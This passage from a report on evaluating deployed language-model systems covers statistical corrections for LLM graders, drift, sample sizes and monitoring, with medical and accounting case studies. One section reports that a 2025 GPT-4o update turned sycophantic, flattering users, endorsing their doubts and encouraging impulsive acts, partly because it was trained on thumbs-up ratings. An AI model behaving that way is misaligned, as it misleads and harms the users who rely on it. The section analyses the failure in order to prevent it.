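| **Total** | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

This grader agrees with the specialists on 86% of memos, slightly above the median in Li and colleagues' review, though its kappa is only 0.58. The raw pass rate is 78%.

If θ is the true share of acceptable memos, the acceptable memos that pass make up q1 × θ of the total. The unacceptable ones that slip through make up (1 − q0) × (1 − θ). Adding the two gives the expected raw rate:

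raw rate = q1 × θ + (1 − q0) × (1 − θ) = (q0 + q1 − 1) × θ + (1 − q0)

In the example, this is 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.3 = 0.78. Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (raw rate + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

With a raw rate of 0.78, the corrected rate is (0.78 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.48 / 0.6 = 0.80. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends this formula, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The formula requires q0 + q1 to be greater than 1, which means the grader does better than chance.

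The raw rate is only two points off because the grader wrongly fails 80 good memos and wrongly passes 60 bad ones, and these errors nearly cancel out. If half of the memos were acceptable, the raw rate would be 60%, ten points too high. If 95% were acceptable, it would be 87%, eight points too low. The firm would also underestimate both progress and decline, because the raw rate moves by only six points when the true rate moves by ten.

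### The uncertainty in a corrected rate

The firm has to estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration sample, a set of outputs that both experts and the LLM grader have judged. Suppose experts judge 200 of the month's 2,200 memos, chosen at random. The grader passes 144 of the 160 memos the experts accept and fails 28 of the 40 they reject. The grader alone judges the other 2,000 memos and passes 1,560, or 78%.

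The corrected rate is 80%, as before. Its standard error has to include the uncertainty in the raw rate p and in both estimates of the grader's accuracy:

standard error = √[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² × q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)

n is the number of memos that only the grader judged (2,000), and m0 and m1 are the numbers of unacceptable and acceptable memos in the calibration sample (40 and 160). The three terms under the square root are 0.000086, 0.000210 and 0.000360. The standard error is 4.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from about 72% to 88%. Lee and colleagues add small adjustments that improve the interval when samples are small. Here, these adjustments move the lower end to 71%.

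Most of this uncertainty comes from the calibration sample. If the grader judged a million more memos, the interval would narrow only from ±8.4 points to ±7.8.

The specialists' 200 verdicts alone give a rate of 80%, plus or minus 5.5 points. So the firm would estimate its overall rate less precisely by using this correction than by ignoring the LLM grader.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats expert labels alone, assuming that the LLM grader can judge an unlimited number of outputs. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the correction is better when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. If the assistant is right 95% of the time, sensitivity and specificity both have to be about 96%. Seven recent LLM graders were all not accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous replies. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough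 on AlpacaEval, an easier test for graders.

Leaving out the correction makes the result look far more precise than it is. The interval around the raw 78% runs from 76.2% to 79.8% and misses the true rate. In Lee and colleagues' simulations of a grader with this sensitivity and specificity, uncorrected intervals almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the grader's errors cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time, as intended.

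It is unsafe to report a good kappa and then treat an LLM's grades as if experts had given them, as many researchers do. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) ran simulations of researchers testing for differences on raw LLM grades. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, false findings were most common when the LLM grader and the human raters agreed almost perfectly.

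### Prediction-powered inference

Another method skips sensitivity and specificity and corrects the average error directly. Prediction-powered inference takes the grader's pass rate on the large set and subtracts the amount by which the grader was too generous on the calibration sample:

θ = p − (1/m) × Σ(grader's verdict − expert's verdict)

Each verdict is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the sum runs over the m memos in the calibration sample. The grader passed 156 of the 200 memos (144 acceptable and 12 unacceptable), while the specialists accepted 160. The grader's pass rate was therefore 2 percentage points too low, and the corrected rate is 78% + 2% = 80%.

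A tuned version controls how much the LLM grader's verdicts count:

θ = experts' rate on the calibration sample + λ × (grader's rate on the large set − grader's rate on the calibration sample)

The number λ is a weight. At zero, the formula ignores the LLM grader and uses only the experts' labels, and at one, it is the plain method above. The tuned version picks the value that gives the narrowest interval. As Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, points out, setting the weight to 1/(q0 + q1 − 1) reproduces the correction based on sensitivity and specificity. All the methods are therefore versions of the same formula, and in the example they differ only in precision:

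| Method | Weight λ | 95% interval around 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' 200 verdicts alone | 0 | ±5.5 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 0.51 | ±4.6 points |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 1 | ±5.5 points |
| Correction for sensitivity and specificity | 1.67 | ±8.4 points |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that this ordering of the last three methods holds in general. With large samples, plain prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than the correction for sensitivity and specificity, unless the grader is perfect. The tuned version does at least as well as the plain one.

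They also compared the methods on users' votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using 10% of the votes as the calibration sample. Tuned prediction-powered inference gave 90% intervals 27 to 30 points wide. Correcting for sensitivity and specificity gave intervals 76 to 96 points wide, which rule out almost nothing. The difference is so large partly because the calibration samples had fewer than fifty votes and the LLM graders predicted the votes poorly. In the tax example, the wider interval is less than twice the width of the narrower one.

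Even the tuned method gains only limited precision from an LLM grader like the firm's. Specialists would get the same interval of ±4.6 points by judging about 290 memos themselves, so the grader's 2,000 verdicts are worth about 90 extra expert labels. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity were both 95%, its verdicts and the existing expert labels together would be worth about 600 expert labels. The firm would therefore gain more from improving its grader than from grading more memos.

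Arawjo gives two rules of thumb for deciding whether an LLM grader is worth using in this way. The grader's squared correlation with human labels should be at least 0.4, and a grader below 0.2 is too poor to use. The firm's grader falls between these thresholds, at 0.34. Arawjo's software also does not report any result based on fewer than 15 human labels.

A grader can help specialists find individual mistakes as well as estimate the overall rate. In the table of 1,000 memos, specialists who read only the 220 that the grader failed would find 140 of the 200 unacceptable ones. They would miss the other 60, so they couldn't tell from the failures alone how many memos were unacceptable.

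### When the calibration sample is out of date

So far the calibration sample has come from the same month's memos. A firm that wants to save its specialists' time might label 200 memos in spring and reuse the labels all year. The results then depend on what has changed in the meantime:

| What has changed since the spring | True rate | Raw rate | Tuned prediction-powered inference | Plain prediction-powered inference | Correction for sensitivity and specificity |
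|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 78% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Memos are much worse | 60% | 66% | 74% | 68% | 60% |
| Grader's specificity is down to 0.6 | 80% | 80% | 81% | 82% | 83% |
| Specificity is down to 0.6 and memos are slightly worse | 76% | 78% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

When only the quality of the memos changes, the correction for sensitivity and specificity still gives the right answer. Prediction-powered inference doesn't, because it assumes the grader's average error is the same as in the spring, and that error depends on the mix of good and bad memos. The tuned version does worst because it relies most on the specialists' verdicts, which describe the spring's memos. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated changes in the true rate in the calibration sample and kept the grader's behaviour constant. Chen and colleagues leave such changes to future work.

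The advantage of correcting for sensitivity and specificity depends on both staying constant. In the third row, the memos are as good as before, but the grader now misses more of the bad ones. The raw rate rises to 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.4 = 0.80, and the old correction turns this into (0.80 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.83. The firm would report a three-point improvement that never happened. The last row is more worrying because the memos have got worse, yet the raw score and all three corrected rates are the same as in the spring.

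This kind of grader drift can happen when the vendor updates the model behind the grader, or when the law changes and the grader keeps applying the old rule. Li and colleagues warn that the same can happen when clinical guidelines change.

Specificity can also fall, breaking the assumption, when the grader stays the same but clients start asking different questions. Suppose the grader catches 80% of unacceptable memos on routine questions but only 40% of those on a new law. If a quarter of the unacceptable memos concern the new law, its overall specificity is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.70. If half do, it falls to 0.60.

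The grader may also be more accurate on one assistant's answers than on another's, which matters when a firm compares two assistants. Fiedler had two LLM graders judge two small models' answers to MMLU-Pro questions. The models were Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. In biology, Gemma 3 was really 4.8 points better, but both graders were much less accurate on its answers than on Qwen 2.5's, and they were particularly bad at spotting its mistakes.

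With Mistral Large as the grader, the raw grades wrongly put Gemma 3 behind by 12.7 points. Correcting both models' grades with the same sensitivity and specificity increased the error, putting Gemma 3 behind by 33 points with an interval that excluded zero. Estimating sensitivity and specificity separately for each model gave an interval more than 100 points wide. Tuned prediction-powered inference, which also used a separate calibration sample for each model, correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but its estimate of 14.9 points had an interval from 5.9 to 23.7 that excluded the true difference.

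Fiedler recommends reporting q0 + q1 − 1 for each model, and the difference between the models, before relying on a shared correction. In biology, these figures clearly showed a problem, since the value for Gemma 3 was only 0.09 with Mistral Large. In mathematics, they looked acceptable because the difference between the models could have been zero, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points when the two models were almost equal. Fiedler chose the two subjects for their contrast, so the results don't show how often such reversals happen, but they do show that a grader calibrated on one model can't be assumed to be equally accurate on the next.

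### Keeping expert labels in continuous evaluation

An LLM grader reduces the number of outputs that experts have to read, but it can't be used to confirm that its own verdicts are still right. Continuous evaluation therefore still needs a small gold-standard set of recent outputs labelled by experts. The firm can use this set to check a new version of the grader and to correct the current month's score.

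The firm can reuse old labels for the first job. When the vendor changes the model behind the grader, the firm can run the new version on the same 200 memos and compare its verdicts with the specialists'. Nagl describes how exam boards do something similar with human markers, slipping in scripts with known scores to catch those who have become stricter or more lenient. But the spring memos don't contain the mistakes made by the autumn version of the assistant, and a change in the law may make some of their labels wrong.

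Correcting the current score takes fresh labels. Labelling a new random sample each month and applying tuned prediction-powered inference is safer than relabelling only when the grader seems to have drifted. A recent sample reflects the grader's current errors, whatever caused them, so the firm doesn't have to decide first whether the grader has drifted. Its sample is too small to show drift reliably. With 40 unacceptable memos, an estimated specificity of 70% has a 95% range of about 14 points either way, so a fall to 60% could easily be mistaken for chance variation.

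If the firm can't afford that every month, it can use the correction for sensitivity and specificity in the months between, as long as the grader, the assistant and the mix of questions have stayed the same. It can also check, at no extra cost, whether the raw rate falls within the range those two figures allow. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the expected raw rate must lie between 30% and 90%. A raw rate of 93% on a large number of memos would give a corrected rate of 105%, which means that the old sensitivity and specificity no longer apply.

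The labels are useful only if the sample includes memos that the grader passed. If specialists looked only at the ones it failed, they would never see an unacceptable memo that it had passed, and the grader's specificity would appear to be 100%. The firm can include extra failed memos to find more bad ones, but it then has to weight the results to match the proportions of passed and failed memos in the month's traffic.

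Specialists should judge the memos without seeing the grader's verdicts. The firm should measure the grader's accuracy on memos it has not used to improve the grader's instructions.

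## Monitoring a system in use

The accounting firm uses the 200 memos that specialists label each month to measure how its assistant did in that month. To monitor the assistant, the firm has to compare the months and decide beforehand how big a change it will act on.

### A monthly routine

The firm logs every memo with the client's question, the documents the assistant retrieved, and the current versions of the model, instructions, rubric and grader. It needs the versions to work out later which change came before a decline. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes such a log at Duke University's health system, where an assistant called Scout answers clinicians' questions about patients' records. For each use of a saved prompt, the log holds the response, its citations, the response time and any feedback.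 When Duke finds a defect, it can look up which users the defect may have affected.

The LLM grader then judges all 2,200 of the month's memos, and specialists read a sample. A random sample contains few bad memos when the assistant is doing well, so the firm adds a targeted sample, such as memos that the grader failed or that concern a new law, and weights the results to correct for the oversampling.

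Suppose the assistant has improved and 90% of its memos are now acceptable. The grader still has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, so it fails 352 memos and passes 1,848. Specialists read 100 from each group, chosen at random:

| | Memos in the month | Memos specialists read | Memos specialists reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grader failed** | 352 | 100 | 44 |
| **Grader passed** | 1,848 | 100 | 4 |

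The specialists rejected 48 of the 200 memos, but this 24% overstates the assistant's failure rate because the sample over-represents the group with more rejections. Weighting each group by its share of the month's memos gives an estimated failure rate of about 10% (0.16 × 44% + 0.84 × 4%). The standard error is 1.8 points, compared with 2.1 points for 200 memos drawn at random from the whole month. The specialists also have 48 bad memos to learn from, whereas a random sample would have given them about 20.

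These readers have to know the work well. In April 2026, clinicians testing a discharge-summary prompt for Scout noticed that the model sometimes misread doses described in prose and added them up wrongly. The output looked plausible, and according to Yeh and colleagues, only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical notes could spot the error. Duke changed the prompt so that Scout copies medication details word for word and does no dose arithmetic, then extended the rule to all users.

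Each fault that specialists find can become a test for later versions. Duke found that part of Scout's search could, in rare cases, fail midway, so that Scout answered without evidence. It fixed the fault and added two tests to run before every deployment. The accounting firm can likewise add the requests behind its worst memos to the fixed set that every new version has to pass. A version that passes can go to a few staff first, while specialists grade extra memos.

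Duke widens access to saved prompts in stages. A prompt on trial with up to about five users is tested on at least five patient cases and has to succeed on accuracy, completeness and relevance in more than 85% of them. A prompt in limited release, to at most about 20 users, needs an evaluation of at least 30 runs. Prompts approved for everyone get ongoing automated fact-checks and audits by an LLM grader.

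Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated these thresholds, and the early ones are lenient. With five cases, "more than 85%" means all five, and a prompt that succeeds on a given quality in 70% of cases would pass about one time in six. Even after thirty runs without a harmful error, the true rate of such errors could be nearly 10%. A small trial can screen out a bad prompt, but rarer errors will show up only in later monitoring.

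### How large a fall a sample can reveal

Suppose the share of acceptable memos falls from 90% to 85%. Samples vary by chance, so the firm needs enough memos to tell a real fall from an unlucky month. The usual formula for the number needed in each of the two periods is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

Here p1 and p2 are the true rates before and after. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so 5% of comparisons would raise an alarm if nothing had changed. The 0.84 sets the power, or the chance of detecting a fall from p1 to p2, at 80%. For a fall from 0.90 to 0.85, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, so specialists would need to grade about 680 memos in each period.

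If the firm relies on the LLM grader's verdicts instead, the pass rate falls only from 84% to 81%. That smaller gap calls for 7.84 × 0.2883 / 0.0009, or about 2,500 memos. The numbers depend heavily on the size of the fall:

| Fall in the true rate | Memos per period, if specialists grade | Memos per period, if the LLM grader grades |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | 200 | 670 |
| 90% to 85% | 680 | 2,500 |
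| 90% to 88% | 3,800 | 15,100 |

The firm drafts 2,200 memos a month. Even if its grader scored all of them, it would have less than an 80% chance of detecting a five-point fall. Specialists would have an 80% chance if they graded 680 memos a month, which would take 113 hours. If they graded 200, their chance would be about one in three.

The figure of 2,500 also holds only if the grader has not drifted. If its specificity fell to 0.6, the pass rate would be 82.5% instead of 81%, which would hide half of the drop.

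A long record of earlier months reduces the number of memos that specialists must grade. If the firm knew the old rate of 90% exactly, it would need only about 320 graded memos from the new period, and a year of monthly samples makes the estimate of the old rate nearly that precise. Otherwise, the firm can accept that 200 memos a month will quickly reveal a ten-point fall but not a five-point one.

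### Keeping false alarms rare

When nothing has changed, a test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Over twelve independent monthly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. If the firm compares every month with the same baseline, the tests are not independent and the chance is somewhat lower, but a baseline that happened to be too high may cause several false alarms in a row. Testing each of twenty topics separately would give a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in any given month.

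The firm could make each monthly test stricter by using a significance level of 0.43%. This would keep the yearly chance of a false alarm at 5%, but it would raise the number of memos needed to detect the five-point fall from 680 to about 1,190.

Sequential methods, which engineers developed for checking factory output, make better use of the data because they carry evidence over from one month to the next. One such method is the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart. Suppose specialists read 200 randomly chosen memos a month. They should reject about 20 if the true acceptance rate is 90% and about 30 if it is 85%, so the firm takes the midpoint, 25. Each month it adds the number of rejections minus 25 to a running total, which it resets to zero if it turns negative. It raises an alarm when the total reaches 8.

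If specialists reject 28 memos a month for three months in a row, the running total rises from 3 to 6 to 9 and triggers the alarm in the third month. No single month's result would have differed significantly from a known rate of 90%. While the true rate stays at 90%, this rule gives a false alarm in roughly 6% of years. If the rate falls to 85%, the rule raises the alarm within two months about two-thirds of the time and within three months about 86% of the time.

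An exponentially weighted moving average works similarly but gives recent months more weight. The sequential probability ratio test compares two stated rates after every new result and stops once the evidence clearly favours one. A firm that plans a fixed number of checks can use a group-sequential design, which divides the permitted 5% chance of a false alarm among them. To check at any time, it can use confidence sequences, intervals that stay valid however often it checks.

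The firm also needs to decide what to do after an alarm, which a participant in Rao and colleagues' workshops found unclear. A sensible first step is to ask the assistant the 400 fixed questions again. If it does worse on those too, the system has probably changed. If it does as well as before, the cause is more likely to be a new kind of question, a new law or a change in the grader.

The firm can also rerun fixed questions without waiting for an alarm. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) tests leading models on about 100 everyday tasks each day. In an early trial in July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to get worse within days, and on July 29 OpenAI reported that it had changed the model after release. The timing is consistent with that change causing the drop, but nine days of scores are weak evidence. Over two weeks in August, scores varied enough that the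 three best models kept changing rank. Each task is worth about one point, so a small drop from one day to the next should not count as evidence that a model has got worse.

### Seven versions of Hyperscribe

Canvas Medical, which sells software for patients' records, has published an account of the whole cycle of testing, release and feedback for its product Hyperscribe. Hyperscribe turns the conversation during a medical visit into entries in the patient's chart. The paper, *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), covers seven versions of the product.

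The researchers tested every version on 823 cases, of which 736 came from real visits by 168 patients and 87 were artificial. Twenty clinicians wrote 5,797 rubrics. For each case, two clinicians separately read three to five of Hyperscribe's notes, picked the best and the worst, and wrote weighted criteria for what the note should contain. An LLM grader then scored both notes three times. The researchers accepted a rubric only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest. About 3,060 rubrics passed this check, and 1,646 went into use, two for each case.

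Each version wrote ten notes per case, half with OpenAI's models and half with Anthropic's:

| Version | Main change | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting point | 54.2% | 84.0% | 90.0% |
| 2 | Prompts and guardrails | 50.7% | 83.9% | 90.0% |
| 3 | Structure of the data | 50.0% | 83.6% | 89.9% |
| 4 | Works through the note by section | 58.5% | 83.3% | 89.0% |
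| 5 | Latest models | 81.0% | 94.7% | 100.0% |
| 6 | Smaller models for simple steps | 81.0% | 94.8% | 100.0% |
| 7 | Shorter prompts | 80.0% | 94.3% | 100.0% |

The median rose from 84% to about 95%, all in one step, when Canvas switched Hyperscribe to newer foundation models, the general-purpose models it runs on. The company's own changes in versions 2 to 4 left the median within a percentage point of its starting value. Shah and colleagues accept that better models probably contributed more than their work on prompts and data. The experiment therefore shows that the test can detect a large improvement, but not that continuous evaluation produced it.

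The test was more useful for checking that changes did no harm. Versions 6 and 7 were attempts to save money, and their scores suggested that the company could do so without making the notes worse. The test is less able to measure further improvement, because at least a quarter of the notes from each of the last three versions earned full marks.

The check on the rubrics also has drawbacks. If a clinician preferred a note for a reason the LLM grader did not recognise, the rubric would fail the check and the reason might drop out of the test. The check could also push clinicians to exaggerate small differences. One described looking for "a distinction without a difference" to satisfy the scoring.

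Canvas also collected 107 comments from clinicians who used Hyperscribe with patients between September and December 2025. Some comments covered more than one subject:

| Subject of the comment | Comments |
|---|---|
| Missing or inadequate chart entries | 42 |
| Praise | 26 |
| Recording controls and workflow | 22 |
| Too much or too little detail | 18 |
| Words attributed to the wrong speaker | 8 |

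The share of comments reporting errors fell from 79% in September to 30% by December, while the share of positive comments rose from 14% to 45%. Shah and colleagues regard this as evidence that their cycle of feedback and repair works.

The comments do not fully support that conclusion. Calculating an error rate from them would require the number of visits, which the researchers do not report, and evidence that users comment equally often on good and bad notes. The figures would change in the same way whether a fault disappeared or a clinician stopped reporting it. The monthly numbers may also be very small, since the percentages are consistent with as few as 14 comments in September and 20 in December. Shah and colleagues warn that the comments may come disproportionately from enthusiastic early users.

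There was also no control group of comparable practices that kept the old version, so the effect of Canvas's repairs cannot be separated from that of other changes, such as users learning how the product worked. The cause of an improvement can be uncertain even for a single fault. For example, Hyperscribe had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as his daughter's. Canvas rewrote the instructions for telling speakers apart and also changed its speech recognition supplier. Complaints of this kind then fell to two, but either change alone might have caused the drop.

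Canvas developed the product, paid for the clinicians' work on the rubrics and ran the study, and some of the authors were its employees or contractors. It therefore had an interest in a favourable result. An independent team could rescore the same versions and follow a random sample of visits instead of waiting for comments.

The comments revealed faults that the rubrics could not. One user found that they had to resume a paused recording before they could stop it, and Canvas redesigned the controls. A rubric that scores finished notes can't detect this kind of fault, however many cases it covers.

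### What the clinicians could not put into criteria

The twenty clinicians had trouble writing criteria for treatment decisions, such as changing a medicine, ordering a scan or arranging a follow-up. One said that the rubrics tended to be generic and missed what mattered in particular situations, mostly in treatment plans. Patients' emotions were also hard to capture. Another recurring difficulty was that Hyperscribe sometimes recorded anecdotes clinicians told about their own lives during a visit as the patient's history.

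Treatment plans also drew many complaints from live users. One praised the rest of a note but said that the plan was only a sentence long. The product thus often disappointed clinicians in the part of the note they found hardest to describe in criteria. The equivalent in a tax memo might be advice on what the client should do next. If the firm's specialists find it hard to write criteria for that advice, they should read some of it every month, even in memos with high scores.

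### What users' ratings can add

User ratings take up none of the firm's specialist time, but few people give them. In *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026), Unell, Fuentes and colleagues studied an assistant in the patient-record system of an academic medical centre. Over about seven months, it handled 74,729 interactions, and users gave 1,196 of them (1.6%) a thumbs up or thumbs down.

The users who rated answers were not typical. Residents used the assistant often but seldom rated it, while registered nurses rated it much more often. Ratings also differed between professions. In cardiology, physicians rejected 9 of the 10 answers they rated, while nurse practitioners rejected 1 of 40. The physicians who gave reasons cited false or missing clinical details. Physicians may have asked harder questions, needed more detail, or noticed mistakes that nurse practitioners missed. If nurse practitioners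 gave a larger share of the ratings, the approval rate would rise even if the answers stayed the same.

Unell and colleagues tried to predict, before the assistant answered, whether the user would reject the answer. They used the wording of the question, the user's profession and department, and which of two models would reply. After cleaning the data, they had 878 rated questions. They trained a simple statistical model on the earlier questions, then tested it over the next 19 weeks, retraining it each week.

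The measure of success was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen rejected case gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen accepted one. Guessing would give 0.5. The model scored 0.618 with only the wording of the question, and adding information about who was asking raised this to 0.719.

How useful the prediction would be depends on where the hospital sets the threshold. The test period contained 427 rated questions, of which users rejected 168 answers:

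| Threshold | Questions flagged | Rejected answers among them | Share of all rejected answers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very strict | 25 | 22 | 13% |
| Moderate | 135 | 80 | 48% |
| Loose | 263 | 138 | 82% |
| Very loose | 415 | 167 | 99% |

Unell and colleagues suggest that the strictest setting could make the assistant decline to answer, and that the loosest could trigger extra safety checks. But the loosest setting flags 97% of the questions, so checking only those would be little different from checking them all. The moderate setting seems better suited to choosing a targeted sample. Users rejected 59% of the answers in a group chosen that way, compared with 39% of all rated answers.

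Users may reject a correct answer because they dislike its style, or accept a wrong one. User ratings can help specialists decide which answers to read, but the ratings can't replace a random sample labelled by experts.

### Monitoring several tasks together

A hospital may use the same language model for dozens of tasks, with too few outputs from any one task to reveal a modest decline in quality. Kellogg and colleagues propose grouping tasks by the capability they share, such as summarisation, information extraction, translation or clinical reasoning. For each capability, the hospital would track measures such as factual accuracy, performance in different groups of patients and how heavily users edit the output.

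In one imagined example, a hospital uses a model to summarise hospital stays, draft notes from visits and write instructions for patients going home. The model occasionally leaves something out in each task, but too rarely to attract attention. When the hospital reviews the omissions from all three tasks together, it finds that they happen when the input is very long. It can then shorten the input for all three.

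The sample-size formula shows when grouping the tasks would help. Suppose experts grade 200 outputs a month from each of the three tasks, and the acceptable share falls from 90% to 85% in all of them. The hospital has about a 33% chance of detecting the fall from one task's outputs and about a 75% chance from all 600 together. But if only one task declines, the combined rate falls by less than two points, and the chance of detecting the decline from the combined outputs drops to 15%. Grouping makes a fault in a single task easier to miss, so the hospital should also check each task's results separately.

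Kellogg and colleagues propose that automatic graders screen outputs frequently and people review the flagged cases less often, with periodic checks of the graders against human judgment. They would reserve individual monitoring for very high-risk uses, such as a model that recommends treatment without a clinician's review. For smaller organisations, they suggest basic safety checks and reading a simple sample manually.

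This is still a proposal. The list of capabilities is provisional, and Kellogg and colleagues warn that a fault may lie in the software around the model and so may not recur in other tasks. The accounting firm could test the idea on its own logs by checking whether past faults in its memos also appeared in the same model's summaries of other documents.

### Declines that evaluation missed

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. To please users, it flattered them, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of how it missed the problem before release.

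The fixed tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released it based on the positive results. OpenAI then monitored early use and feedback for two days and concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. On April 28 it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

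A larger trial would probably not have helped. The trial used measures such as thumbs up and thumbs down, and people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI had also added those ratings to its training signals, so it was partly checking the model with a measure it had trained the model to improve. The sample-size formula accounts only for chance, so without a written criterion against flattery, more data can make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

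OpenAI said afterwards that it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about behaviour block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and the user trial looked good. This gives expert readers more authority than they would have if releases depended on an overall score, but testers' impressions will sometimes delay a version that is fine.

Later in 2025, faults in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models caused a different kind of failure. Anthropic's incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), describes one bug that affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4 and got worse from August 29. Another affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from August 26 to September 5. Anthropic said detailed user reports helped it find the bugs.

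The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* lists three faults: Anthropic's systems sent some requests to the wrong servers, inserted odd characters or broken code into some answers, and chose lower-quality responses too often. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's postmortem, which says that the company's evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

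Intermittent faults are hard to detect from an average. If a fault spoils 2% of requests at random and the assistant otherwise answers 90% acceptably, the overall rate falls only to 88.2%. Experts would have to grade about 4,700 outputs in each period to detect that drop. If all the spoiled requests passed through one server and the log recorded which server handled each request, a few dozen outputs from that server would make the fault obvious. Logs should therefore record each request's route as well as the model version.

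In March and April 2026, users complained about Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product, made on different dates:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | What testing found beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, for speed | March 4 | April 7 | Slightly worse results on most tasks, but much faster |
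| Deletion of old reasoning after an idle hour | March 26 | April 10 | Reviews and automated tests missed a bug |
| Instruction to write shorter replies | April 16 | April 20 | No decline in the tests that Anthropic ran |

The first change was a misjudgment about what users wanted. Anthropic knew about the small loss in quality and expected people to accept it in exchange for speed. The second contained a bug. The software was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when someone returned to a session, but it kept deleting it at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. A test that starts a new session for each question would never trigger this bug.

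Anthropic later investigated the third change by removing instructions one at a time and running a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for two versions of the model. Anthropic does not give the number of items or tests, so the 3% is hard to interpret on its own. With enough tests, one will show a drop by chance, though a drop in both versions makes chance less likely. The company withdrew the instruction immediately, which was reasonable because the only downside of removing it was longer replies.

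Anthropic writes that it began investigating the complaints in early March but at first could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. It now plans to run a broad set of tests for every change to the assistant's standing instructions and to release riskier changes gradually. It also wants more of its staff to use exactly the version that customers have, instead of the one for testing new features.

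### Obstacles outside the statistics

Rao and colleagues' report, published as NIST AI 800-4, collects obstacles like these from three workshops and 87 papers. It divides monitoring into six kinds:

| Kind of monitoring | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? |
| Operations | Is the service reliable? |
| Human factors | Are its interactions with people clear and of good quality? |
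| Security | Can someone attack or misuse it? |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it benefit people more widely? |

A system can run reliably and still produce incorrect output. Hyperscribe's software completed 99.6% of its attempts to write a note, and automatic retries usually fixed the errors it encountered. That is a good operational result, but it doesn't show whether the notes were right.

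The report documents the difficulties practitioners face, but does not measure how common they are or test remedies. For functionality, participants named the lack of trustworthy labels, agreed baselines and thresholds for action. Labels for live outputs may also arrive late. A tax authority might question a deduction two years after the firm sent the memo, by which time the assistant will have changed several times. The firm should keep a record of the assistant's version with the memo for at least that long, so that it can trace a late correction to the version that made the mistake.

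Logs are often scattered across systems. The accounting firm may keep the memo in one system and the search results in another, while its vendor records which model replied. Unless all three records share a request number, nobody can reconstruct what happened.

Protecting privacy can make monitoring harder. Anthropic's privacy rules protected users but kept its engineers from examining many of the conversations in which the 2025 bugs appeared. Duke has Scout's users acknowledge that their use is logged for safety and improvement. The firm could limit full logs to a few reviewers and give everyone else copies without clients' details, but some tax errors depend on those details.

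Participants also said feedback was hard to collect. They expected people to ignore pop-up surveys, or to answer only when unhappy. The response rate at Unell and colleagues' hospital was indeed low, but about 61% of the ratings in the test period were positive, so people there did not answer only when unhappy.

Other obstacles were cost, a shortage of qualified staff and employees' use of AI services through personal accounts. Outputs from those accounts never enter the organisation's log, so neither a random nor a targeted sample can include them.

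## Refreshing a test without losing comparability

The accounting firm learns from monitoring which questions its fixed test lacks, such as those on the new deduction for people aged 65 and over. Adding them keeps the test relevant, but new scores then can't be compared directly with old ones. If the assistant scored 92% in spring and 88% on the updated test, it may have got worse, or the new questions may be harder.

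This problem arises constantly in living benchmarks, which add or replace items on a schedule by a documented procedure. Three medical examples, LiveMedBench, LiveClin and BRIE, differ in where new items come from, who checks them and what happens to the old ones.

### How three living benchmarks renew their questions

For LiveMedBench, Yan and colleagues collect threads every week from four online communities where verified physicians answer medical questions in English or Chinese. They keep text-only threads from January 2023 onwards that have a verified physician's reply. Three model agents then process each thread:

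1. The Screener separates the patient's account, the question and the physician's advice, and drops threads that lack any of them.
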